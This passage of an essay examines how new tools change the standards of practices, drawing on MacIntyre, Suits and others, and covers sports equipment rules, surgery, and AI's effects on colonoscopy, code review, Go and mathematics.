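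He calls this attitude radical hope, which is hope for a good that the people hoping don't yet have the concepts to understand. Less extreme versions are common. Someone who starts to learn a difficult instrument because a friend loves it may be unable to say what is so good about playing it, and MacIntyre's child playing chess for sweets is in much the same position. Those learners can rely on people who already know what is good about the practice, but the Crow had nobody like that. Lear therefore thinks they needed a new kind of courage, to go on without being able to say what they were being brave for.

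Such a hope is hard to test, because almost any later life could count as the unknown good. A leader could also use the same words to persuade people to accept something terrible. Lear compares Plenty Coups favourably with the Lakota leader Sitting Bull, who went on resisting, but many readers will feel that resistance was an equally honourable response to conquest. The Crow kept some of their land but lost most of it. Lear's account is more than encouragement because the hope ruled out both despair and pretending that the old life would return. In 1921, at the burial of the Unknown Soldier near Washington, Plenty Coups laid his war bonnet and coup-stick on the tomb.

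### Preferences that adapt

People who grow up after a change usually like the life they know. This is weak evidence that the change was good, because they might have liked many other lives just as much. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why.

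He distinguishes adaptation from deliberately changing your own desires and from learning. If someone has merely adapted, we expect the preference to change back when the old option returns, but people don't usually unlearn what they have found out. Suppose the runner who bought the watch leaves it at home for a year. If she soon forgets about pace and loves racing her friends up the hill again, she had probably just got used to the watch. If she still notices when a run is badly paced and thinks it matters, she has learned something about running. The test is rough, because some habits also last a long time.

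Martha Nussbaum discusses much more serious cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge how people are doing only by asking whether they are satisfied. She uses a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics. She also accepts that adapting our desires to what is possible can be healthy, as when children stop wishing they could fly.

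A list like hers works well for the worst losses. If a new tool leaves people hungry or powerless, it has harmed them even if they say they don't mind. But nothing on the list requires that anyone be able to throw a dart or race by feel, so we can't use it to judge whether the loss of a particular excellence was serious.

The same difficulty comes up with work. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that meaningful work is just one of many things workers want from their jobs. Ron Beadle and Kelvin Knight have replied, using psychological research on motivation, that a strong preference for external goods such as money is often adaptive. Bernacchio and Sinnicks (2025), in *Practice, Reason, and the Good*, point out that this reply assumes some account of what is good for human beings. Without one, a critic can call any preference distorted simply because he doesn't share it.

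Taylor similarly points out that someone with an incurable addiction to smoking will always want to smoke, but this doesn't show that smoking is worthwhile. He contrasts desires that no longer matter once we lose them, such as wanting a strawberry ice cream, with goals that we think we would be worse people for abandoning. So we would want to ask the hunters of Igloolik whether they think they would be missing something important if they stopped caring about the wind and snow, as well as whether they would give up their receivers.

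### Choosing before you know

Even someone who chooses a tool freely may not know what she is choosing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way and also change what you care about. Her most famous example is becoming a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they are judging by what they care about now that they are vampires. Her realistic example is having a first child.

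These choices are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which people estimate how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. Paul argues that we can't estimate how good an outcome would be if we don't know what it is like, and that we can't simply rely on our present preferences if the choice will replace them. Other people's reports are of limited help because they describe how things turned out for those people. Paul suggests that we sometimes have to choose instead by asking whether we want to discover what the new life is like and who we would become.

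People can try most tools and put them away. A hunter could borrow a bow for an afternoon, but that would not show him what archery is like after ten years. If MacIntyre is right that only experienced people can judge internal goods, the hunter can't properly compare the bow with his current weapon until he has spent years using the bow.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to choose when a person's values change over time in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats the person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who disagree about how good each option is. He argues that the person should take a weighted average of the values these selves give each option, and choose the option with the highest average.

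Suppose the runner is still deciding whether to buy the watch. We can invent some scores out of ten. The last row shows how her future self would score whichever kind of running she had taken up.

| | Running by feel | Running with the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 9 | 2 |
| Present self | 5 | 6 |
| Future self | 7 | 9 |

If she gives her past self a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.5 and her future self 0.3, running by feel scores 1.8 + 2.5 + 2.1 = 6.4. The watch scores 0.4 + 3.0 + 2.7 = 6.1, so she should keep running by feel. If she moves just 0.1 of the weight from her past self to her future self, running by feel scores 6.2 and the watch scores 6.8, so she should buy it.

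The result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rational people can choose quite different ones. He thinks past selves can have some claim on us, for example when they made sacrifices for something we are now tempted to abandon. Many people would disagree and give the past no weight, on the grounds that nobody is left to benefit.

The scores also have to be on the same scale. Perhaps people with watches get used to rating everything, and the future self gives a 9 where an equally enthusiastic person who runs by feel would give a 7. If we correct the 9 to a 7 and keep the second set of weights, the watch drops to 6.0 and running by feel wins again. Pettigrew discusses this problem, which also arises when we compare how much two different people want something. A tool can also get a high future score just by making its users very fond of it. So Pettigrew's method can help someone decide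 consistently, but it can't show that the future self is right.

### Practices in good order

We can't find a judge who hasn't been shaped by some practice, so we could instead ask whether a practice helps people become better judges. MacIntyre writes about practices that are "in good order", and Bernacchio and Sinnicks use his later work on human nature to explain what this involves. They focus mainly on work that produces goods and services, but most of what they say applies to other practices too.

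In their view, a good practice teaches people to reason about what to do. Participants should get better at setting aside what they want at the moment, as when an accountant resists social media and finishes tedious checking. They should be able to question the reasons that authorities give them, as a junior doctor must when a senior one makes a wrong diagnosis. They should be able to imagine doing things differently. They should also understand how the practice affects the rest of their life and the common good. An engineer may design safer aircraft but work such long hours that she hardly sees her children, and a good practice would make it easier for her to think about this.

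Bernacchio and Sinnicks argue that we must look for these abilities over time, because a practice can look fine at any one moment. When Elizabeth Blackwell applied to Geneva Medical College in New York in the 1840s, the students who voted on whether to admit her assumed the proposal was a joke. She became the first female doctor in the United States and told her own students not to accept medical authority blindly. Medicine improved partly because some of its members learned to see their own prejudice.

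These criteria are useful for judging a tool because they don't favour either side's skills. We can ask whether Igloolik's younger hunters can recognise when a receiver's route is dangerous and choose another, and whether they can explain to an elder why they use the receiver. We can ask the running club whether anyone is still free to say that a slow run was a good one. If a tool makes people less able to ask such questions, that is a reason to distrust their approval of it.

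However, a practice could meet all of these criteria and still have lost something valuable. A club might argue thoughtfully about pace for years when none of its members remembers racing by feel. We can use the criteria to check whether people are in a good position to judge, but such people can still miss things. The claim that practices develop reasoning in this way also rests on MacIntyre's philosophy and some well-chosen examples. Bernacchio and Sinnicks do not measure whether accountants or engineers reason better because of their work.

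Bernacchio and Sinnicks take up the problem of the changed judge through the Cummins Engine Company, which MacIntyre admired for putting excellent engines ahead of higher profits. Its engineers learned to care about good combustion engines, which contribute to climate change. They ask how people with those standards could come to see that their work might need to change radically. Part of their answer is that nobody can reason well with other people while lying to them, threatening them or ignoring them. Engineers learn this by arguing with each other about engines, but it applies equally to arguments with outsiders. The engineers therefore have a reason to listen to a climate activist who has never built an engine and thinks they should stop building them.

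## How do practitioners decide which tools to allow?

Engineers who listened to a climate activist might stop building something because it harms other people, even though it works well. Sports officials sometimes ban equipment because it works too well. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Suits explained why this stranger reason can make sense.

### Why games need obstacles

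Suits starts with a goal that we can describe without mentioning a game, such as getting a golf ball into a hole or crossing a line ahead of other people. The rules forbid some efficient ways of reaching that goal, such as cutting across the infield in a race. Players accept these rules only because they make the game possible, which Suits calls the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for game. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

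He illustrates this with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert and learns that a rule forbids going through B, the quickest way. He would hear more concerts without the rule, so he asks Jones, who is making the same journey, to sign a petition against it. Jones refuses because he is in a race. He doesn't particularly want to be at C, only to get there before his rival Robinson without going through B, so he would have no race if the petition succeeded.

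A more efficient tool can therefore spoil a game by removing the difficulty that people play for. Suits also thinks games give people abilities they have no use for in ordinary life. He says a good golf swing is useless in any other human pursuit. This supports the constitutive reading, at least for games.

But officials can't decide which tools to ban from his definition alone. Runners already wear shoes, and nobody thinks this ruins running. Suits says only that someone who invents a game has to avoid rules so loose that the game becomes too easy or falls apart, and rules so tight that nobody can play it. To rule on a new shoe or swimsuit, officials also need some idea of which difficulties matter.

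### The full-body swimsuits

In 2008, many of the best swimmers began racing in full-body suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane, a plastic. Scientific American's *Michael Phelps continues to pile up medals* cites an Associated Press count of 108 world records that year and nearly 30 more by late July 2009. Some people called the suits "doping on a hanger", according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reducing carbon foot sprints*.

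FINA, the world governing body for swimming, first tried to limit the suits without banning them. In March 2009, it adopted the Dubai Charter. Swimming World's *FINA Releases Information on FINA Bureau Meeting, Approves Speedsuit Restriction Proposal* (2009) lists the charter's limits. According to FINA (2009), a commission then reviewed 348 suits from 21 manufacturers. FINA approved 202, rejected 10 for failing the buoyancy or thickness tests, and told manufacturers to modify the other 136 because those suits could trap air or water. On 24 July, FINA's congress voted for much stricter rules, which FINA enforced from 1 January 2010.

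| | Dubai Charter, March 2009 | Rules from January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's suits | Shoulders to ankles | Navel to knees |
| Women's suits | Shoulders to ankles | Shoulders to knees |
| Greatest thickness | 1 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Greatest buoyancy | 1 newton | 0.5 newton |
| Material | Any that followed the body and did not trap air | Woven, knitted or braided textiles that water and air can pass through |

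Deccan Herald's *FINA confirms bodysuit ban* describes the ban's aim as a return to the time when the emphasis was more on the swimmer than on the suit. Suits's account makes sense of this aim, because a suit that helps hold a tired swimmer high in the water does part of what she would otherwise have to do with strength and technique.

Swimmers still wear suits, and manufacturers still try to make them fast. Nobody could have worked out from the idea of a swimming race that 0.5 newtons of buoyancy is acceptable and 1 newton is too much. FINA chose a balance between swimmer and suit close to one that people remembered from a few years earlier. This is a reasonable way to decide, but it depends on the sport's history, and FINA might have chosen differently if the suits had arrived gradually over thirty years.

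The ban also came after swimmers had set records in polyurethane suits. FINA let those records stand, so swimmers in textile suits had to beat those times to set new records.

### Running shoes

World Athletics, running's governing body, had a similar problem with Nike's Vaporfly shoes, which have a thick foam sole and a carbon-fibre plate. Athletes wearing them took 31 of the 36 podium places at the six major marathons in 2019, according to Dezeen's *Nike avoids Vaporfly running-shoe ban ahead of Tokyo 2020 Olympics*. That October, the Kenyan runner Eliud Kipchoge wore a special version to run the marathon distance in under two hours, though the controlled conditions made his run ineligible for records.

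On 31 January 2020, World Athletics limited the soles of elite road-racing shoes to 40 mm and allowed only one rigid plate, as Phillips reported in *World Athletics puts the brakes on Nike's record-breaking shoes* (2020). The new rules banned Kipchoge's special version of the Vaporfly but not the versions already in the shops. From 30 April, a new shoe also had to be on open sale for four months before anyone could race in it. World Athletics gave protecting "the integrity of the sport" as one of its reasons in the official statement, reprinted as NACAC's *World Athletics modifies rules governing competition shoes for elite athletes* (2020).

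World Athletics' later statement, *New athletic shoe regulations approved by Council* (2021), explains more about how the organisation weighed its reasons. World Athletics wanted to support innovation without creating unfairness or "a paradigm shift in athletic performances". It limited sole thickness to 20 mm for track and field events, but delayed the limit until November 2024 because companies had already invested in thicker spikes. It also considered capping energy return, roughly the share of each step's energy that the shoe gives back to the runner, but decided against it because there were too many variables and a cap might affect manufacturers.

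Companies could therefore keep making faster shoes within the limits. At the London Marathon in April 2026, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30, the first official marathon time under two hours, and the runner-up also finished in under two hours. Capital FM's *The Shoes Worn To Shatter Marathon Record* (2026) reports that both men wore the first racing shoe of its kind to weigh less than 100 grams. Its sole was 39 mm thick, according to Metro Libre's *Coe destaca el "extraordinario entusiasmo" provocado por el récord de maratón*, an interview with Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics. Coe denied that the shoes made the achievement less impressive and said it was not his organisation's role to oppose innovation.

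World Athletics has also relaxed its rule that shoes must be on open sale. Athletes can now wear approved "development shoes" in many races before the public can buy them, but generally not at the Olympics or World Athletics' own championships (Athletics Illustrated, 2026). Andreas Almgren won the 2026 New York City Marathon in a Nike shoe that was not yet on sale (Carveth, *Andreas Almgren Won New York in a Nike Apex*, 2026).

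FINA tried to restore an older standard, while World Athletics mostly accepted a new one and tried to slow further change. Fairness doesn't settle which was right. If everyone can get the same shoe, a race may be fair but might still reward something different from what runners used to admire. People who want to protect a particular excellence therefore need a separate argument from the one for equal access.

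We also can't assume that these rulings express what athletes value. World Athletics is what MacIntyre calls an institution, as distinct from a practice, and it openly considered the interests of shoe companies as well as those of runners. It also wrote its 2021 rules to exempt amateur clubs, so the running club with the watches would have to decide for itself whether to allow thick soles in its races.

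### Hunters who choose simple bows

Some hunters voluntarily limit their own equipment. One hunter, writing for Traditional Bowhunter, describes giving up a compound bow, which uses pulleys to make the string easier to hold back, for a simpler recurve bow. He switched partly because the compound bow hurt his injured shoulder. He also values the recurve's shorter range, which forces him to get closer to an animal, and he likes aiming without sights. He makes his own arrows, and quotes the conservationist Aldo Leopold's remark that someone who kills a trout with a fly he made himself has scored "two coups, not one".

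This hunter thinks it makes no practical difference whether the bow leads people to such values or people choose the bow because they already hold them. Which comes first does matter, though, for the claim that tools change values, and his own story seems to include both. He had loved hunting for years, but he could hardly have chosen the new bow for the pleasure of making wooden arrows if he had not yet made any.

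Hunting with a simple bow is harder when everyone else has a rifle, because rifle hunters can shoot from much further away and may frighten the deer. Many American states reduce this problem with separate archery seasons, which let people keep an older way of hunting without asking everyone else to give up their rifles. These seasons also suit wildlife agencies, because archers usually kill fewer deer and can hunt for longer without reducing the herd too much. But a separate season creates arguments about what counts as a bow. Crossbows are especially controversial because a mechanism holds the string back until the hunter is ready to shoot.

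*The Good Hunter*, a doctoral project that began in 2022, makes a broader argument about hunting in the United States, which has about 16 million hunters. It treats hunting as a practice in MacIntyre's sense and as a game of skill worth playing for its own sake. On this view, people damage hunting when they treat it mainly as a way to manage wildlife and judge it mainly by how efficiently hunters kill. By that measure, a hunter who spends a day getting close to one deer and then decides not to shoot has achieved nothing.

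This argument is persuasive for people who hunt for recreation, but much less so for people who need the meat. An Inuit archer who made the caribou hunt harder just to test himself would have let down everyone who depended on him.

Treating any hunt as a game is also a problem because the deer hasn't agreed to play. If a simple bow makes a hunter more likely to wound an animal that then escapes, the animal suffers for the difficulty he chose. So he can't give up a quick kill for the sake of the challenge, as he might give up other kinds of efficiency. A good bowhunter can reduce the risk of wounding an animal by refusing doubtful shots, and other bowhunters would probably admire him for it.

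### Practices that companies helped create

Swimmers and bowhunters were protecting practices that already existed. Whelan (2025) argues in *The Virtue of External Goods in Action Sports Practice* that MacIntyre and his followers can't explain how people create new ones. His examples are action sports such as snowboarding, skateboarding and mountain biking, where companies that sold new equipment often played a large part in creating them.

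Sherman Poppen developed the Snurfer, a forerunner of the snowboard, in 1965, and the Brunswick Corporation sold about 750,000 of them over fifteen years. Jake Burton Carpenter thought riding one "could be a sport", and in 1977 he founded what became Burton Snowboards, partly to get rich quickly. Whelan argues that nobody could have created snowboarding for its internal goods, because they didn't exist yet, and that people who deliberately create a practice must therefore want external goods, such as money or status.

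He thinks these motives also help a practice after it has started. Companies usually have to help riders get better if they want to make money from them, because serious riders reject brands that don't seem to belong to the sport. One professional climber turned down a lucrative offer from Adidas for this reason.

Whelan is right that institutions don't always arrive after a practice is doing well and then threaten it. But his argument about motives is weaker. Carpenter presumably saw something worth doing in riding a Snurfer, or he would have had no reason to think it could be a sport. He could have enjoyed sliding down a hill on a board before anyone had standards for doing it well. Whelan counts enjoyment as an external good because people can find it in many activities, whereas MacIntyre thinks the enjoyment of an activity can be internal to it. So some of what Whelan calls external motivation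 would not worry MacIntyre. MacIntyre can also accept that people start for the wrong reasons, since the child in his chess example first plays for sweets.

Riders in these sports mostly welcome better equipment and use it to attempt something harder. Whelan calls their standard of excellence "dangerous progress", because they most admire people who perform very difficult tricks where a mistake could seriously hurt them. They often look down on terrain that someone has made easier. In Suits's terms, they keep the game difficult by adding obstacles, so they have less need to ban tools.

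This leads to serious injuries. At the 2021 Red Bull Rampage, a mountain-bike event, injuries kept five of the 17 riders who had a chance to compete out of the final day. A sixth won the prize for best trick by landing a front flip off a drop of about 50 feet, then attempted a backflip and broke both hip sockets.

Whelan suggests that people who care about practices might celebrate the social and economic order that encourages this progress, instead of resisting it as MacIntyre wants. He acknowledges the injuries and describes how social media adds to the pressure on both professionals and amateurs. But that pressure makes the progress harder to celebrate, because Suits's players accept their obstacles voluntarily, and a rider who attempts a jump mainly because he fears losing his sponsors is less free to refuse it than Jones was to avoid B. Before calling such progress a gain, we would want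 to know whether riders can turn down a jump without losing the respect of other riders.

### When other people need the result

A patient wants a result, just as Smith wants to get to C. Suits points out that outside games, it is irrational to add obstacles for no further reason. If a sport bans a better tool, its athletes only race more slowly, but if a surgeon refuses one, patients may suffer or die.

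In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the surgeon works through small cuts using a camera. Patients generally recover faster than they do after the older operation, which needs one large cut. A surgeon who was superb at the older operation might miss feeling the organs with his hands. His loss would be real, but it would not justify giving his patients the larger cut.

Surgeons can have good reasons to refuse a tool. Suits notes that people outside games often rule out an efficient means because of its other consequences, as when countries fight without nuclear weapons. Surgeons might refuse a new instrument because it causes more injuries or because nobody has tested it properly. A patient could share these reasons, but not the objection that the instrument makes the operation too easy, unless the ease hides some risk to her.

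A surgeon doesn't have to choose between the internal goods of surgery and the patient's health, because we can't describe excellent surgery without mentioning what happens to the patient. Health can look like an external good, since people can also get it by resting or eating well, but an elegant operation that leaves a patient worse off than a clumsy one would have is not excellent. So when keyhole surgery proved better for patients, it also changed what surgeons had to do to be good at their work. A surgeon who kept to the older method out of pride would be failing by the standards of surgery, as well as harming patients.

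The harder conflict is with MacIntyre's other internal good, the life a person leads in doing the work. A tool might help patients a little but make a surgeon's day much duller. How much the dullness should count depends on the size of the benefit and whether the people who need the work have a choice. A furniture maker can insist on hand tools because customers who want a cheaper table can go to someone else, but a patient with a burst appendix doesn't have that option. If two methods are equally good for patients, surgeons can reasonably choose the one they find more rewarding. A small benefit to patients may also not be worth having if the work becomes so unpleasant that good surgeons leave.

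People also have to be careful about how they measure the product. A hospital could count the operations each surgeon completes in a week, and a new machine might raise that number. But patients also need someone who will notice an unexpected problem or advise them not to have an operation. Surgeons who object to the machine because it leaves no time for this are defending their patients' interests as well as their own standards. The complaint in *The Good Hunter* about the efficiency of the kill is similar, except that in surgery the people who lose most, the patients, are outside the practice.

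Sometimes patients need surgeons to keep an old skill. A surgeon who finds heavy bleeding or scarring during a keyhole operation may have to switch immediately to open surgery, the older method. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep teaching open surgery, even if most operations no longer require it. This reason would disappear if keyhole operations became so reliable that surgeons never had to switch, whereas a fencing club can keep teaching swordsmanship for as long as its members enjoy it.

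## What is AI changing in mathematics, Go, programming and medicine?

Some hospitals now use AI during colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The software marks possible growths on the screen. A doctor who relies on it may get less practice at spotting growths without help, much as a surgeon who always operates through small cuts may get worse at open surgery.

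That would be a loss of skill, and it could happen without any change in what doctors think good work is. Doctors might also come to believe that a sharp eye was never an important part of the job, which would be a change in their standards and could happen even if their skills stayed the same. Most research on AI measures how well people do by a fixed standard, so we can learn about lost skills from it but very little about changing standards.

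### Finding growths without AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies judge themselves partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. When doctors find adenomas more often, fewer of their patients later develop bowel cancer or die of it.

The best-known evidence that AI weakens this skill is a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out the 1,443 examinations. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points,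 so the true fall could be small or large.

The study was not randomised, and something else may explain the fall. For example, doctors might have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among everyone else. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Doctors may instead have looked less carefully when the software was off, which would matter just as much to patients but might be easier to fix. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of deskilling.

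AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one unusually talented trainee could have made much of the difference. Both results could still be right, because the software might teach beginners where to look and let experts look less carefully.

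Some researchers also question whether the detection rate is still a good standard. AI raises it largely by finding very small growths, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* points out that nobody yet knows whether this prevents many deaths. The same review reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may put patients through procedures and worry without preventing any cancer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* calls for studies of what happens to patients after AI finds more growths.

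When doctors had to find every growth themselves, a high detection rate was a fairly good sign of careful work that helped patients. Software can raise the rate without making anyone more careful. Doctors may therefore need a different measure, but its purpose would still be to protect people from cancer. This fits the realisation reading, since the general good has lasted and doctors disagree about what now counts as achieving it.

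### Writing more code and reading less of it

Programmers usually propose a change to a program in a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

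The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of this increase, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when someone started using AI and then kept rising as they used it more.

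The increase is probably real, because pull requests also got longer (the median went from 35 to 61 lines) and only a small part of the increase came from working more days. Its size is much less certain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive ones may have used it most. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects that were not significant at the usual 5% level. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so most firms should probably expect a smaller increase.

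Reviewers could not keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often, but He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure would miss many problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain.

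The typical reviewer among these programmers went on writing comments in about three reviews a month, while approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. This suggests that reviewers weren't losing the skill of reviewing code, since they practised careful criticism about as much as before. But a much smaller share of the code benefited from it, so a young programmer whose code used to get comments may have lost more than the reviewer did.

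Reviewers of open-source software, which anyone can read and contribute to, also seem to give AI-assisted work little attention. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. People with no ownership of the code submitted 67.5% of them. When contributors with little ownership used AI, reviewers approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. The pattern was the reverse for code people wrote without AI.

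A controlled experiment gives better evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, and randomly assigned some of them to work with an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than people who let it write the code. The quiz came soon after one short session, so we can't tell whether the gap would last through years of work.

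None of these studies asked programmers what they admire. The company's target shows what its managers wanted to count, and MacIntyre would warn us not to confuse an institution's rewards with the standards of a practice. If human attention and judgment have become the bottleneck, as He and colleagues think, good reviewers would become more valuable to the company. Programmers may not respect them more as a result, and some may still reserve their admiration for someone who can write a beautiful function without help.

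### Go since AlphaGo

Go professionals have had superhuman programs for about ten years, much longer than programmers or doctors have. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Strong programs later became available to everyone, and professionals began to study with them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, compared with the move the program would have chosen. Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that no professional had tried before in the same position, and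 the quality of these new moves improved.

This is encouraging evidence about skill, because the players had to face each other without the machine's help. But Shin and colleagues used a program to rate the moves, so a player who had memorised the openings it rated highly would score well without understanding them. Such a player could also look original the first time he used an idea taken from the program. And because professionals everywhere got access to AI at about the same time, there was no group without it to compare them with. Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have" prompted players to leave their traditional strategies.

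Go players changed their minds about particular moves. Teachers used to tell pupils not to invade a corner early at the 3–3 point, because they thought it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AI programs did it constantly, and professionals soon followed them. On the instrumental reading, players had always wanted moves that help them win, and they learned that they had been wrong about this one. That seems correct for this case, so a change in what players praise can come entirely from better information.

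A change in what they enjoy is harder to explain this way. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player could not beat AI, and told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he had stopped enjoying the game. The rules still allowed him to find moves as fine as before. Perhaps he missed the prestige, which is an external good. But he may also have valued searching for moves at the limit of what anyone knew, where a human player can no longer expect to be. We can't infer from one retirement how other professionals feel, and many of them still compete in front of large audiences.

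Broadcasts of professional Go games now often show an AI's estimate of each player's chance of winning. Viewers can see immediately that a bold move was a mistake, whereas they used to wait for experts to debate it. Like the watch in the running club, the number is easy to compare and hard to ignore, so it could lead people to value accuracy more and boldness less. That is a reasonable guess, but Shin and colleagues measured the quality and novelty of moves, not what people thought of them.

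### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians have long argued openly about their standards, so we have much better evidence of what they say they value. In *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao lists about twenty things the phrase could mean. Good mathematics might solve an important problem, introduce a powerful technique, explain something clearly or show good taste in what to work on. It might also be elegant, useful or deep. Tao thinks there is no obvious way to rank these qualities, and warns that a field can go wrong if it pursues only one or two of them. One of his examples is a field that mostly uses ad hoc methods to solve unrelated problems.

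Tao's main example is Szemerédi's theorem. Any set that contains some fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, must also contain evenly spaced runs of any length, such as 5, 12, 19, 26. Mathematicians found several very different proofs, and the ideas in each led to discoveries elsewhere. Tao suggests that mathematics is good partly because it tends to lead to more good mathematics. If he is right, nobody can fully judge how good a proof is when it first appears.

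In 2026, AI began producing proofs much faster than anyone could make this kind of judgment. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which states that the disproof had already inspired further work. In September, it claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

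Then on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). An independent advisory group of mathematicians said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who proved this would win an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

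Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and that a company representative said about half the results had been published without full verification. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But people still have to examine the assumptions and decide whether the result matters, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains.

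If most of these results hold up, they will be excellent problem-solving. They do much worse on other parts of Tao's list, especially clear explanation. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

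### Solutions without understanding

Many mathematicians had already objected to this way of working. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Until recently, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the idea until it was clear enough to put in a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that understanding would follow, just as a high detection rate used to be a sign of careful doctors.

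The medallists say that AI can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. They add that mathematicians often give students problems to develop their abilities, so an answer from a machine may defeat the purpose. Another signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares getting a solution from AI to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

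The comparison works for people who want to climb. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation has a solution is more like Suits's traveller Smith, who only wants to get to the concert. Mathematicians also differ from Suits's racer, because they don't value difficulty for its own sake. They think people usually come to understand a proof by working it out, and they would presumably welcome an easier proof that explained more.

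Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, remembers trying at about age 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two *n*th powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another *n*th power if *n* is greater than 2. He started with the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those differences differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences between *n*th powers always leads to a constant, equal to 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot.

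He didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and the earlier solution made no difference to what he learned. So a problem can still teach people after someone, or some machine, has solved it. A child today could enjoy the same discovery, but she would have to resist asking a chatbot for the answer.

Professional mathematicians stand to lose more, because they usually hope to discover something first. In 2025, the mathematician van Doorn decided to finish some problems while he was still better than AI, explaining, "I want them to be mine" (Quanta Magazine). Wanting to be first is partly a wish for prestige, but van Doorn also seems to have wanted to do the work himself. That is closer to MacIntyre's idea of the good of a certain kind of life.

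Young researchers also need results to get jobs. A job is an external good, but without one it is hard to spend a life on mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, suggested that OpenAI's release had wiped out the research programmes of many people early in their careers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, sees a chance that human expertise in the subject will disappear completely (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

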